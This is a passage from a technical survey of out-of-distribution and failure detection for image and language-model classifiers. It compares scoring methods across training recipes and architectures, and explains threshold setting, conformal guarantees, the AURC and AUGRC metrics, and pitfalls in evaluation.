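| "A2" recipe from the timm library | 79.9% | 0.867 |
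| Second TorchVision recipe | 80.9% | 0.743 |

The AugMix and contrastive networks have almost the same accuracy, but their AUROCs differ by more than 0.1. The rise at the lower end also comes mainly from adversarially trained networks, so it may reflect the strength of that training more than accuracy. Calibration was not a useful guide either, because its weak relation to detection came almost entirely from the same networks.

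Krumpl and colleagues describe two earlier studies with more optimistic results. Vaze and colleagues (2022) found that classifiers with higher accuracy on known classes were better at recognising unknown ones, and Galil and colleagues (2023) found a similar relation across many pretrained networks. Both studies compared different architectures, so a more accurate network could also be a larger one with richer features. Krumpl and colleagues removed that difference by using only ResNet-50s. The findings are compatible, because moving to a better architecture may well improve detection, while raising accuracy by two points within the same architecture may harm it.

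The choice of score probably matters too. The earlier studies relied on confidence or a small set of baseline scores, and confidence has a built-in connection to accuracy. Krumpl and colleagues measured how well three scores separated OOD inputs from ID inputs that the network got right, and from those that it got wrong:

| Score | Right ID vs wrong ID | Right ID vs OOD | Wrong ID vs OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
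| Confidence | 0.848 | 0.907 | 0.677 |
| KNN | 0.632 | 0.891 | 0.840 |
| GRAM | 0.500 | 0.897 | 0.897 |

The AUROC over all ID inputs is the average of the last two columns, weighted by the network's accuracy. If those two columns stayed fixed while accuracy rose from 60% to 80%, the AUROC of confidence would rise from 0.815 to 0.861 only because the network would misclassify fewer ID inputs. KNN would rise from 0.871 to 0.881, and GRAM would stay at 0.897.

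This can't be the whole explanation, since the rise and fall also appeared within each group. But it does mean that a study using only confidence is likely to find a stronger link with accuracy than one using GRAM.

The first column matters just as much when choosing a score. GRAM is no better than chance at telling correct predictions from incorrect ones. This helps when detecting new classes, but it makes GRAM useless for catching errors on familiar inputs.

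### What the newer recipes do to the scores

To see why some recipes hurt detection, Krumpl and colleagues compared the original network with three others. MixUp trains on blends of two images and their labels, and CutMix, as described earlier, pastes a patch of one image into another. The second TorchVision recipe uses both, together with label smoothing, stronger augmentation and averaging of the weights over training. With iNaturalist's photographs of species as OOD data, the FPR95 of two scores rose steeply:

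| Training | Maximum logit | ReAct |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 30.6% | 16.8% |
| MixUp | 57.7% | 40.5% |
| CutMix | 70.9% | 58.5% |
| Second TorchVision recipe | 77.5% | 88.6% |

ReAct is much better than the plain maximum logit on the original network but clearly worse on the last one. Someone who chose ReAct based on a benchmark of ordinary ResNet-50s would have picked the worse of the two scores for the TorchVision network.

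Label smoothing partly illustrates the mechanism. With ordinary labels, the loss keeps falling as the correct logit's lead over the others grows. With 1,000 classes and smoothing of 0.1, the target probability is 0.9001 for the correct class and 0.0001 for each other class, so the loss is lowest when the correct logit leads by log(0.9001 / 0.0001), or about 9.1. A larger lead increases the loss. Very easy images therefore no longer produce much larger logits than other images, and the familiar scores fall in a narrower range. MixUp and CutMix also use labels split between classes, which should have a related effect.

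The features also varied less and had smaller norms under all three recipes, and near-zero activations were more than a hundred times as common in the TorchVision network as in the original. ReAct exploits a difference in activation patterns, so it loses its advantage when that difference disappears. Scores based on distances or feature statistics, such as KNN, the relative Mahalanobis distance and GRAM, degraded less.

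The differences between networks were often largest on the extreme and synthetic images, even though these look easier to detect than the near-OOD images that get most of the attention. The final layer may have lost the simple information that distinguishes these images, while GRAM can still use it from earlier layers. A detector that rejects unfamiliar animals may therefore still accept a handwritten digit.

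Krumpl and colleagues also tested four vision transformers trained only on ImageNet. The distance-based scores and GRAM again performed well, while methods that reshape activations did much worse. Four models is a small sample, but the wider tests of ASH described earlier gave similar results.

### A small convolutional network and a fine-tuned transformer

Claros Olivares and Brockmeier studied this question with a convolutional network (VGG-13) trained from scratch and a large pretrained vision transformer fine-tuned on the task. They trained both models on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-100 with broader classes, and TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. Their main measure was AUGRC, the share of inputs that the system both accepts and gets wrong, averaged over all thresholds.

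Instead of naming one winner, they used statistical tests to find groups of scores that were tied for best. These are the scores that appeared most consistently in the top groups:

| Inputs to reject | VGG-13 | Fine-tuned transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on familiar data | confidence, GEN | confidence, GEN |
| Near-OOD | energy, maximum logit, NNGuide | GradNorm, kernel PCA error |
| Further from the training data | NNGuide, fDBD, CTM | GradNorm, kernel PCA error |

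NNGuide adjusts a classifier score using the nearest training features. CTM compares an input's features with the typical features of each class. GradNorm measures the size of a gradient with respect to the network's weights. The kernel PCA error measures how poorly a new input's features can be reconstructed from the main patterns in the training features.

Claros Olivares and Brockmeier attribute the split to the shape of the feature space. In the VGG-13 trained on TinyImageNet, the features of each class lay close to their average, and those averages nearly matched the weights of the last layer. Distance from every class average is therefore a sign that an input is out-of-distribution, which suits CTM. The transformer kept more structure from pretraining, so its class averages summarized its features less well.

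This is plausible, but the two models differ in architecture, size and pretraining, so the comparison can't show which difference matters. Generalising across models is also risky. GradNorm, for example, was among the best scores on this transformer but among the weaker ones on the ResNet-50s of Krumpl and colleagues.

For the same reason, I would be careful with Claros Olivares and Brockmeier's conclusion that the learned features matter more than the scoring rule. In the ResNet-50 study, the choice of model alone explained 10% of the variation, the choice of score alone explained 7%, and the pairing of the two explained 21%.

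They also tested Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random activations at test time and combines the results of 50 passes. For errors on familiar data, the best AUGRC with dropout was 6% lower (better) than the best without it on TinyImageNet, but 16% higher on CIFAR-10. On OOD data, the gains for TinyImageNet were only about 1% to 3%, which is small for a method that needs 50 passes per image.

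### Models trained on one kind of image

The benchmarks so far use training sets with a wide range of subjects. Many practical classifiers are trained only on images of one subject, such as leaves or tissue slides, and the standard output scores can fail badly for these classifiers.

Shah (2026), in *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18 to sort photographs of apple leaves into healthy leaves and four diseases. It did this well, with an average accuracy per class of 93%. The AUROCs for detecting other kinds of picture were another matter:

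| Detector | Cars | Textures | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.482 | 0.775 | 0.415 |
| Energy | 0.516 | 0.777 | 0.404 |
| Confidence from separate yes/no outputs | 0.751 | 0.844 | 0.794 |
| Energy after training with outliers | 0.938 | 0.942 | 0.952 |

Confidence was no better than chance at detecting cars and worse than chance at detecting flowers, so a flower usually got a higher confidence than an apple leaf. Reversing the score wouldn't help, because it would raise the AUROC for flowers to 0.585 but lower the one for textures to 0.225.

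The third row replaces the softmax with a separate yes-or-no output for each class, so a low probability for one disease doesn't have to raise the probability of another. This change needed no OOD data and didn't reduce accuracy. Training for the last row used 1,600 general photographs as outliers. It raised their energy and lowered that of the leaf images, so the outliers get a lower energy score (the negative energy), which marks them as less familiar. This reduced accuracy by about one percentage point.

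Shah's comparison has no feature-distance score, so it leaves open whether the leaf network's features could still tell a car from a leaf. The experiments of Yang, Kar and colleagues suggest that they often can. These are the average AUROCs for pretrained ResNet-50s, each fine-tuned on one of eight narrow datasets:

| Score | Images from other sources | New classes from the same source |
|---|---|---|
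| Confidence | 0.810 | 0.730 |
| Energy | 0.817 | 0.729 |
| KNN | 0.874 | 0.722 |
| ViM | 0.908 | 0.737 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.912 | 0.724 |

For images from other sources, the Mahalanobis score outperforms confidence by 0.10. For new classes from the same source, such as an unfamiliar type of tissue, all five scores are within 0.015 of each other and none works well, so comparing them would mostly waste time.

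Yang, Kar and colleagues use only training data to check whether features have collapsed. They compute the share of the total variance that lies along each principal direction, then the entropy of these shares. The exponential of that entropy is the effective rank. It is 6 if the variance is divided equally among six directions, and close to 1 if nearly all of it lies along one. On six of the eight datasets, the effective rank was 0.86 to 1.15 times the number of classes, although the network had 2,048 features. On a dataset of varied photographs of rocks, it was about 62 times the number of classes.

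A low effective rank suggests that the Mahalanobis distance may work poorly, but does not establish that it will. The distance still averaged 0.912 on foreign images, even though most of these networks had collapsed features.

Contrastive training had worked well with KNN on CIFAR-10, but here it lowered AUROC on images from other sources, from 0.874 to 0.827 for KNN and from 0.912 to 0.859 for Mahalanobis.

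Two medical benchmarks summarised by Claros Olivares and Brockmeier seem to disagree about which scores are best because they test for different problems. OpenMIBOOD (Gutbrod and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 post-hoc methods on 14 medical datasets. Feature-based methods did better than probability-based ones in most scenarios, and methods that excelled on everyday photographs often failed. Bungert and colleagues (2023) looked for confident wrong answers under shifts such as image noise or a new data source. None of the more elaborate methods they tried consistently beat plain confidence. A reasonable starting point is therefore to use feature-based scores to detect unfamiliar scans and confidence to detect likely mistakes.

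### Pretrained features, before and after fine-tuning

Pretraining on varied images helps only if fine-tuning preserves the learned features. Shah's leaf classifier also started from ImageNet weights, but its confidence score still didn't show that a car was unfamiliar.

The DINOv2 results of Yang, Kar and colleagues show the trade-off directly. They computed the Mahalanobis distance with a frozen DINOv2 and with the same type of network after fine-tuning on each narrow dataset:

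| Network | Images from other sources | New classes from the same source |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 0.996 | 0.623 |
| Fine-tuned | 0.914 | 0.727 |

Fine-tuning makes the network better at noticing a new type of tissue, but worse at noticing that a photograph isn't a tissue slide.

If the system can run a second network, it makes sense to keep the frozen one to screen out foreign images and use the fine-tuned classifier's own scores for the rest. Rejecting an input when either score is low will also reject more of the familiar inputs, so the two thresholds have to be set together. The frozen network won't solve the harder problem of detecting new classes, on which even the fine-tuned network reached only 0.727.

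### Image–text models

Models such as CLIP don't need a trained classification layer. CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text, trained so that an image and its caption get similar vectors. It classifies an image by comparing the image's vector with those of phrases such as "a photo of a cat" and picking the phrase with the highest cosine similarity.

Maximum concept matching (MCM), which Ming and colleagues introduced in 2022, turns these similarities into an OOD score by applying a softmax to them. If s₁ to s_K are the similarities to the K class names, the score is

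max exp(sᵢ / T) / Σ exp(sⱼ / T)

This score is softmax confidence computed from similarities instead of logits, and the only task information it requires is the class names.

Negative labels add words for things outside the task. Jiang and colleagues proposed this in 2024, choosing a large number of words whose text vectors are far from those of the class names. The score is the share of the softmax that goes to the real class names:

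Σ exp(sᵢ / T) over class names / Σ exp(sⱼ / T) over class names and negative labels

Suppose the classes are cat, dog and lorry, and the negative labels are "aircraft" and "teapot". The similarities below are invented, but real ones also tend to fall in a narrow range:

| Picture | cat | dog | lorry | aircraft | teapot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Aeroplane | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.14 |

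With T = 1, MCM gives 0.354 for the cat and 0.341 for the aeroplane. Both scores are close to one third because the similarities are small compared with T, but the cat scores higher, as it should. With T = 0.01, the scores are 0.998 and 0.936. The negative-label score at T = 0.01 is above 0.999 for the cat and about 0.001 for the aeroplane, since "aircraft" now gets nearly all of the probability.

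The example makes negative labels look better than they are, because the list happens to contain the right word. "Fox" is close in meaning to "dog", so a method that selects words far from the class names may well leave it out, and the probability for a picture of a fox then goes to "dog". Adding "fox" by hand fixes this case but risks rejecting dogs that look like foxes.

In the previous section's terms, the negative labels are a proxy for the OOD data. They work when they resemble the OOD inputs the model receives, and they're easy to change because editing a list of words requires no images or retraining.

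MCM and negative labels test whether a picture belongs to one of the listed classes, not whether it resembles CLIP's training data. An aeroplane therefore counts as "unfamiliar" if aeroplanes aren't on the list, even though CLIP has probably seen many of them. For specialised images, both scores depend on the encoders having learned the specialised names, so I'd first try the model on labelled images from the listed classes. If it can't classify those, its similarities are a poor basis for rejecting other images.

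### Language models used as classifiers

A prompt can turn a language model into a classifier by listing the options, say (A) complaint, (B) question and (C) praise, and asking for one letter. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Dividing the probabilities of A, B and C by their sum gives a distribution over the options, and the largest value serves as the confidence score.

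This division throws away information, much as the softmax does with logits:

| Message | A | B | C | Total | Option confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.90 | 0.6 |
| Second | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.6 |

For the second message, 90% of the probability went to tokens outside the list. The model might have replied that none of the options fits, or it might only have begun with "The answer is". The total probability outside the list is worth recording as a separate score, but comparisons make sense only between inputs with the same prompt. Another possibility is to add an explicit "none of these" option, which is a kind of negative label. Testing on familiar texts will show how often the model chooses it by mistake.

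Option confidence still measures doubt about the label, and the evidence on text gives little reason to trust that doubt as a sign that an input is unfamiliar. Li and colleagues tested a BART model whose output scores were little or no better than chance at flagging sentence pairs from other datasets. Mahalanobis distance, by contrast, did well on the types of document that Balachandran left out of training.

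Both results come from models trained for a particular task, so they're only indirect evidence about a large general-purpose model that answers a prompt.

A prompted model also has no training set that defines the task, so the builder has to define "familiar" by collecting typical inputs. If the builder has access to the model's internal activations, they can use them to measure how far a new input is from that collection. Otherwise, they can measure the distance with a separate text encoder, but this will flag texts that are unusual for the encoder, which may not be unusual for the classifier.

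Two quick checks apply to any prompted classifier. The first is to list the options in a different order. If the confidence changes much, part of it comes from the position of the answer, and averaging over several orders should help. The second is to reword the prompt, since a detector that depends on one exact wording will need a new threshold whenever somebody edits the prompt.

### Where to start

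The table gives a score to try first, though another may work better. Confidence is also worth computing whenever it's available, because it takes almost no extra work and is the obvious choice for catching wrong answers on familiar inputs.

| Type of model | Data at hand | Score to try first | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any classifier with only its outputs available | familiar inputs | confidence for errors, energy for new classes | whether many familiar classes look alike |
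| Convolutional network with ordinary training | training images | SCALE or ReAct | whether KNN does better, and whether simple images such as digits get through |
| Convolutional network trained with MixUp, CutMix or label smoothing | training images | KNN, relative Mahalanobis or GRAM | how far the logits of familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap |
| Fine-tuned vision transformer | training images | Mahalanobis on normalised features | whether GradNorm or the kernel PCA error does better |
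| Classifier for one kind of image | training images and a general pretrained network | Mahalanobis on the frozen pretrained network, for foreign images | new classes from the same source, and the effective rank of the features |
| CLIP-style model | class names | MCM, then negative labels | things that closely resemble the listed classes |
| Language model choosing among options | typical texts for the task | option confidence for errors, feature distance for unfamiliar texts | other option orders and other wordings of the prompt |

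## Setting the threshold and testing the detector

A score becomes a detector once it has a threshold. The builder then has to measure how that detector behaves on inputs that played no part in building it, which works best in this order:

1. Decide whether the detector should find new classes or catch wrong answers. (The third job, estimating accuracy over a whole batch, needs no threshold on single inputs.)
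2. Hold out familiar inputs that neither the classifier nor the score has used. If the data come in groups, such as several scans of one patient, keep each group whole. Near-copies of training images tend to get unusually high scores, which would set the threshold too high.
3. Fix the threshold on these inputs and leave it alone.
4. Test on near-OOD inputs, far-OOD inputs, and inputs from known classes that look different from the training data. None of them should have influenced the score, its settings or the threshold.

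Each group in step 4 needs its own result, because a detector can do well on one and badly on another.

Step 2 may require dividing the data into several sets. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) split CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images into five. It used 45,000 images to train the network and 2,000 to select the checkpoint. The other three sets had 1,000 images each, and were used to compute class averages for a distance score, to fit combinations of scores, and to set thresholds, respectively. It used the official test set only at the end.

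### How many flags are right

Suppose a detector with an FPR95 of 40% receives 10,000 inputs, 1% of which are OOD. It rejects 5% of the 9,900 in-distribution inputs, or 495, and 60 of the 100 OOD inputs. Only 60 of the 555 rejected inputs are therefore OOD.

| Share of inputs that are OOD | Familiar inputs flagged | Unfamiliar inputs flagged | Unfamiliar inputs let through | Flags that are right |
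|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 495 | 60 | 40 | 11% |
| 10% | 450 | 600 | 400 | 57% |

Both rows describe the same detector, and its FPR95 and AUROC don't change between them because neither measure depends on how common OOD inputs are. More than half of this detector's flags are correct only if more than 7.7% of inputs are OOD. Anyone planning to have people review the flags needs at least a rough estimate of that share.

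A lower threshold reduces false alarms. Accepting 99% of familiar inputs would cut false alarms from 495 to 99. If the detector then caught 35 of the 100 unfamiliar inputs instead of 60, 26% of its flags would be correct, but it would miss the other 65. The better threshold depends on how much effort a review takes and how much harm a miss causes.

### Conformal p-values

A conformal p-value converts a score into a controlled false-alarm rate. It compares a new input's score with those of n held-out familiar inputs:

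p(x) = (1 + number of held-out inputs that score S(x) or lower) / (n + 1)

If three of 99 held-out inputs score at least as low as the new input, the new input's p-value is (3 + 1)/(99 + 1), or 0.04. The detector flags the input if this p-value is at most a chosen level α, such as 0.05.

If the new input comes from the same distribution as the held-out ones, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. Its chance of landing among the lowest five is 5%, or less if scores tie, so the detector flags at most 5% of familiar inputs on average. This limit on false alarms holds for any score, but it doesn't guarantee that the detector will catch unfamiliar inputs. A random score would flag 5% of familiar and unfamiliar inputs alike.

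The p-value is also not the probability that the input is familiar. In the example with 1% OOD inputs, the detector flagged inputs that scored within the lowest 5% of familiar scores. Their p-values were therefore at most about 0.05, but 89% of them were familiar.

With n held-out inputs, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so a detector with fewer than 19 held-out inputs can never flag anything at α = 0.05. The 5% false-alarm rate is also an average over possible held-out sets. The true rate varies from set to set, with a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points for sets of 100 inputs and about 0.7 for sets of 1,000.

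### Capping the error rate

A guarantee that limits the error rate among accepted answers is more useful for catching wrong answers. It requires labelled held-out data and an allowance for chance, since the true error rate among accepted answers may be high even if a threshold accepts 20 held-out answers without a mistake.

Gogulapati used the Clopper–Pearson bound, a standard upper limit for a proportion. If m accepted answers contain no errors, the bound on the error rate is 1 − δ^(1/m), where δ is the permitted chance that the bound is wrong. With δ = 0.05, certifying an error rate below 5% requires at least 59 accepted answers with no errors.

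The minimum of 59 error-free answers applies to one threshold chosen in advance. Trying many thresholds and keeping the best makes a lucky result more likely, so Gogulapati divided δ by the 315 combinations of score, threshold and sample size in the study. This raises the minimum to 171.

With 1,000 labelled images and a 5% error limit, entropy accepted 84.8% of the test images, and 2.05% of those answers were wrong. The error rate was below the limit because guaranteeing the limit requires a cautious threshold. Combining confidence and entropy with a feature distance reduced the accepted share to 80.6%. With only 250 labelled images, no threshold could be certified for that combination or for the distance alone. The study covers one training run on one dataset. Its distance also ignores correlations between features, so the results aren't a fair test of the Mahalanobis score.

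### When familiar inputs drift

Both guarantees assume that future familiar inputs follow the same distribution as the held-out ones. A new camera or a change of season can break this assumption even if no new classes appear.

Suppose familiar scores are normally distributed and the threshold rejects the lowest 5%. If the new camera lowers every score by half a standard deviation, the false-alarm rate rises to 13%. A drop of one standard deviation raises it to 26%, which in the 1% example means about 2,570 false alarms instead of 495. Drift can also raise the scores, which makes false alarms rarer but may cause the detector to accept more unfamiliar inputs from the same camera.

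Jaeger and colleagues set thresholds on CIFAR-100 validation images to guarantee an error rate below 15% among accepted answers. Their confidence score came from ConfidNet, an additional network trained to predict the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class. The guarantee held on new images from the same distribution but began to fail on corrupted images, starting with the least cautious thresholds.

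A sudden change in the share of flagged inputs is the easiest warning sign to monitor, but it doesn't distinguish drift from a real influx of new classes, so someone has to look at a sample of the flagged inputs. Recomputing the threshold on recent inputs can restore the false-alarm rate if those inputs are all familiar. If 2% of them are unfamiliar and have the lowest scores, a threshold that rejects the lowest 5% rejects only about 3% of the familiar inputs and lets more unfamiliar ones through than a threshold set on familiar inputs alone.

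### "OOD" depends on the purpose

Suppose a hospital installs a new scanner and the classifier still labels its images correctly. A technician who monitors the equipment wants the detector to flag these images, but a doctor who relies on the labels and a researcher looking for unknown diseases do not. A test of the detector should therefore count flagging them as correct for the technician and as a mistake for the other two.

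In *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, Averly and Chao propose a model-specific definition for cases like the doctor's. The detector should accept an input if the deployed classifier labels it correctly and reject it otherwise. So it should reject every input from a new class and every misclassified input from a known class, whether or not the input looks like the training data.

This definition resolves the earlier disagreement about covariate shift. Rejecting every shifted input makes sense if the classifier gets them all wrong, and accepting every one makes sense if it gets them all right, but real classifiers get some right and some wrong.

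Averly and Chao also set the threshold to accept 95% of correctly classified ID inputs instead of 95% of all ID inputs. Suppose a classifier gets 800 of 1,000 ID inputs right. The usual threshold rejects 50 inputs. If 40 of those are misclassified, it rejects only 10 correctly classified inputs. Under the new rule, the detector can reject 40 correctly classified inputs, so the threshold can be higher and the detector will catch more OOD inputs.

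In tests on ImageNet classifiers, the best score depended on the classifier and on whether the inputs to reject were new classes, misclassified shifted images or misclassified familiar images. Confidence did well on both kinds of misclassified image, often better than more elaborate scores. Misclassified shifted images were easier to detect when the classifier was more accurate on shifted images.

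The drawback is that retraining the classifier changes which inputs the detector should reject, so two classifiers effectively have different test sets. A classifier that makes many obvious mistakes can get a higher failure-detection AUROC than one that makes a few subtle mistakes. A fair comparison has to consider both the number of mistakes and how well the score detects them.

### Risk–coverage curves

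A risk–coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage as the threshold falls. Coverage is the share of inputs the system accepts, and selective risk is the error rate among them.

Suppose five answers, ordered from most to least confident, are right, wrong, right, right and wrong. Accepting only the first gives a risk of 0, and accepting the first two gives ½. Accepting the first three, four and five gives ⅓, ¼ and ⅖. The average of the five risks, 0.30, is the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC), and lower is better. A more accurate classifier or a better ranking can reduce it.

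Jaeger and colleagues used AURC in FD-Shifts, a benchmark that compares scores from several fields on the task of catching a classifier's failures. Its six main datasets include tissue slides and wildlife-camera photographs. The tests cover ordinary test images, unseen subclasses of known classes, 15 kinds of image corruption at five strengths, and new classes. The new-class tests leave out familiar inputs that the classifier gets wrong, so accepting them neither improves nor worsens a score's result.

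These are the results for a vision transformer on CIFAR-100, with AURC multiplied by 1,000:

| Test images | Confidence | Maximum logit | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same distribution as training | 14.2 | 23.5 | 21.4 |
| Unseen subclasses | 70.0 | 86.1 | 158 |
| Corrupted images | 69.0 | 79.0 | 83.4 |
| New classes from CIFAR-10 | 238 | 226 | 219 |
| New classes from TinyImageNet | 255 | 253 | 222 |
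| House numbers | 456 | 452 | 470 |

Values can be meaningfully compared only within a row. The house-number row has the highest values largely because that set contains 26,032 images, while the other new-class sets contain 10,000 each, and every accepted new-class image counts as an error.

Plain softmax confidence was the best method overall. Either it or a version averaged over dropout passes was best or close to best on every part of the benchmark except new classes. The comparison shows that methods designed to find new classes can be worse at catching the errors their users often care about. It left out energy, KNN and ViM, so it doesn't establish that confidence beats every score.

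Jaeger and colleagues also found a numerical fault that can make confidence look like a worse detection score than it is. Very high confidences round to exactly 1, so the detector can no longer rank them. For the transformer trained on CIFAR-10, this affected 82% of confidences at the usual 32-bit precision. The AUROC for detecting failures was 0.859 at 32 bits and 0.949 at 64 bits. A large group of scores at exactly 1 indicates the fault, and computing the softmax in 64 bits or raising the temperature first reduces it.

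### Correcting the curve

Three of the four researchers who chose AURC for FD-Shifts later co-wrote a paper criticizing it. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) points out that AURC gives far too much weight to a few confident mistakes. The system accepts its most confident answers first, so a mistake among them is averaged over few other answers and raises the error rate sharply.

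*Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) gives a formula for this weight. A mistake at position r among N answers adds 1/r + 1/(r + 1) + … + 1/N to the sum that AURC then divides by N. Traub and colleagues therefore proposed AUGRC, the measure that Claros Olivares and Brockmeier used, which divides the accepted mistakes by all inputs, not just the accepted ones. With 1,000 answers, the weights are:

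| Position of the mistake | Weight in AURC | Weight in AUGRC |
|---|---|---|
| 1st (most confident) | 7.49 | 1.00 |
| 10th | 4.66 | 0.99 |
| 500th | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1,000th | under 0.01 | under 0.01 |

Moving a mistake from first to tenth place in the ranking cuts its weight in the AURC by more than a third, although the ranking as a whole hardly changes.

AUGRC also has a simple relation to accuracy, a, and the AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones, A:

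AUGRC = (1 − A) · a · (1 − a) + ½(1 − a)²

With 90% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.9, the AUGRC is 0.014. A perfect ranking would give 0.005 and a random one 0.05. Raising either accuracy or AUROC always improves AUGRC, but it doesn't always improve AURC.

The correction changed which scores were among the top three of 13 on five of six datasets. In one comparison on CIFAR-10, the method with lower accuracy and worse ranking had the better AURC. Four confident mistakes, out of 446 in total, caused the first four peaks in the other method's risk curve. Most of the images behind such mistakes were ambiguous or mislabelled, so AURC may partly measure errors in the test labels. The good result for confidence doesn't seem to depend on this flaw, since Claros Olivares and Brockmeier also found confidence among the best scores for errors on familiar data when they used AUGRC.

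If AURC and AUGRC simply count errors, they treat confusing two breeds of dog the same as missing a tumour. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves that two systems can have equal AURC even when one makes more serious mistakes than the other. AUGRC can use a severity score for each mistake instead of a count, but the builder has to supply the scores.

### Known objects in OOD test sets

OOD test sets often contain objects from the training classes. If 10% of the images in a set do, a perfect detector correctly accepts most of them, but these count as errors, so its measured FPR95 is 9.5% and its AUROC is 0.95. This problem is easy to spot by looking at the test set's highest-scoring OOD images. If many show known classes, they were wrongly labeled as OOD.

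*In or Out?* (2023) found this contamination in the usual OOD sets for ImageNet and introduced a cleaner set, NINCO. It has 5,879 images from 64 classes, and its creators inspected every image for ImageNet objects, according to *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025). Many detectors worked better than earlier results had suggested. But many pairings of detector and classifier failed on simple synthetic images, so contamination doesn't explain every poor result.

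The familiar set can be contaminated too. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) examined 2,597 ImageNet validation images that an earlier relabelling project had not assigned to any ImageNet class. They identified 655 as showing something outside the 1,000 classes, such as a Denison barb (a small fish) labelled "electric ray". Another 962 did show an ImageNet class, and the annotators couldn't settle the remaining 980. The 655 images make up 1.3% of the validation set, so a detector that correctly rejected them all would use up 1.3 of the 5 percentage points of false alarms that FPR95 allows. The images to inspect for this contamination are the supposedly familiar ones with the lowest scores.

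Rozumnyi and colleagues turned the 655 images into an OOD test set. FPR95 ranged from 64% to 80% across eight classifiers trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet, even with the best of 21 scores for each. These images had already misled human annotators, so the test is deliberately hard and doesn't estimate how often a deployed detector would fail.

Most out-of-distribution (OOD) datasets come from a different source than the in-distribution images, so a detector can separate the two by image style instead of content. To check for this, one can collect images of known classes from the OOD source. If the detector flags these about as often as it flags images of new classes, it is probably responding to the source.

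### Tuning on the test outliers

Choosing the best of 21 scores on the same images used for the final result makes that result look better than it should. If all 21 had a true FPR95 of 70% and independent measurement errors on the 655 images, the lowest measured FPR95 would still be about 67% by chance. In practice, the scores' errors are correlated, which reduces this effect, but the choice can also favour a score that happens to suit one test set.

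Allowing two thresholds creates a similar problem. Li and colleagues extend AURC to systems that use both an OOD score and a confidence score by taking the lowest risk that any pair of thresholds achieves at each level of coverage. They describe the result as an optimistic bound. Adding a second score can never make this measure worse, because one threshold can be set to accept everything, which leaves a single-score system. A second score can make results worse when the thresholds are fixed in advance.

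The usual signs that a detector was tuned on the test outliers are that the best score or setting changes from one OOD set to the next, or that performance drops on a set nobody has used. Separate datasets for tuning and testing help, but they can still be too similar. Shah also trained the apple-leaf classifier with the outlier photographs as an extra "other" class. The AUROC was then at least 0.999 for cars, textures and flowers. None of those images was in the training data, but the network may only have learned to separate apple leaves from everything else. Pear leaves or an unknown apple disease would be a more demanding test.

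### Different numbers of classes

Some scores change when the number of possible answers changes, even if the model's evidence stays the same. *Rethinking Vacuity for OOD Detection in Evidential Deep Learning* (McNamara, 2026) found this fault in tests of language models that answer multiple-choice questions.

Evidential deep learning trains a model to give each of K options a non-negative amount of evidence. Adding 1 to each amount and summing gives S, and the model's "vacuity" is K/S. A higher vacuity is supposed to mean a less familiar input. With four options and total evidence of 12, vacuity is 4/16, or 0.25. Adding a fifth option with no evidence raises it to 5/17, or 0.29. If the code adds this option only to the OOD questions, the extra option alone makes them look less familiar.

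McNamara fine-tuned Llama3-8B on a set of four-option science questions and used ARC-Challenge, another set of science questions, as OOD data:

| Options counted for ID questions | Options counted for OOD questions | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 0.581 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.851 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.926 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.581 |
| 8 | 8 | 0.581 |

This mismatch occurred in the published code of several projects, which counted five options for the ARC questions although 99.5% of those questions have four. The setting seems to have spread from one codebase to the others.

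It is suspicious when near-OOD and far-OOD sets get almost the same AUROC. When the in-distribution and OOD questions had different numbers of answer options, one model's AUROC was 0.972 on the easier ARC questions and 0.939 on mathematics questions, a more distant subject. When all the questions had four options, the figures fell to 0.545 and 0.723.

The fault can also affect confidence and entropy if the extra option takes some of the probability. Dividing entropy by the logarithm of the number of options didn't reliably fix it, and the mismatch still inflated AUROC by up to 0.311. Using the same number of options for in-distribution and OOD questions does fix it reliably. If the OOD questions were written with five options, removing one changes the questions, so it's better to choose a test set that already has four.

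## Using synthetic samples to test and train the detector

Someone who has no suitable OOD images can generate some. Generated inputs can be used to test how a finished detector responds to a known kind of input, or to train the classifier to give OOD inputs low confidence. The same kind of input shouldn't be used for both, because a detector trained on Gaussian noise will probably reject Gaussian noise even if it has learned nothing else.

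### Simple inputs as unit tests

Developers can test a detector on inputs it should obviously reject, such as pure noise. These tests are like unit tests in software, which each check one small behaviour that has an obvious right answer. The inputs are very easy to generate, need no labels, and can be reused every time the classifier changes.

| Input | What a rejection shows | What an acceptance shows |
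|---|---|---|
| Random noise at several strengths | the score falls when an image has no objects or shapes | some fine texture counts as strong evidence for a class |
| Flat colours, including black and white | an empty image doesn't look familiar | the score may favour small activations, or the code may mishandle constant images |
| Valid image with a dead block or missing colour channel | the score responds to this fault | harmless if the classifier is still right, a missed failure if it is wrong |

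The tests should start from the raw input, because some faults are in the code around the network. Suppose the preprocessing divides each image by its own standard deviation. If an image's pixels all have the same value, its standard deviation is zero, so the score may come out as "not a number". Both S(x) ≥ τ and S(x) < τ are then false. Code that accepts an input only if S(x) ≥ τ will reject the image, but code that rejects an input only if S(x) < τ will accept it.

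Tests with simulated sensor faults should cover a range of severities. Suppose that blacking out 10% of each held-out image leaves the classifier's accuracy at 94%, while blacking out 40% lowers it to 55%. A detector meant to catch wrong answers should accept most images in the first group and reject many in the second. Scores computed from single images can't detect a camera that keeps sending the same old frame, because the frame itself looks normal. Catching that fault requires checking timestamps or changes between frames.

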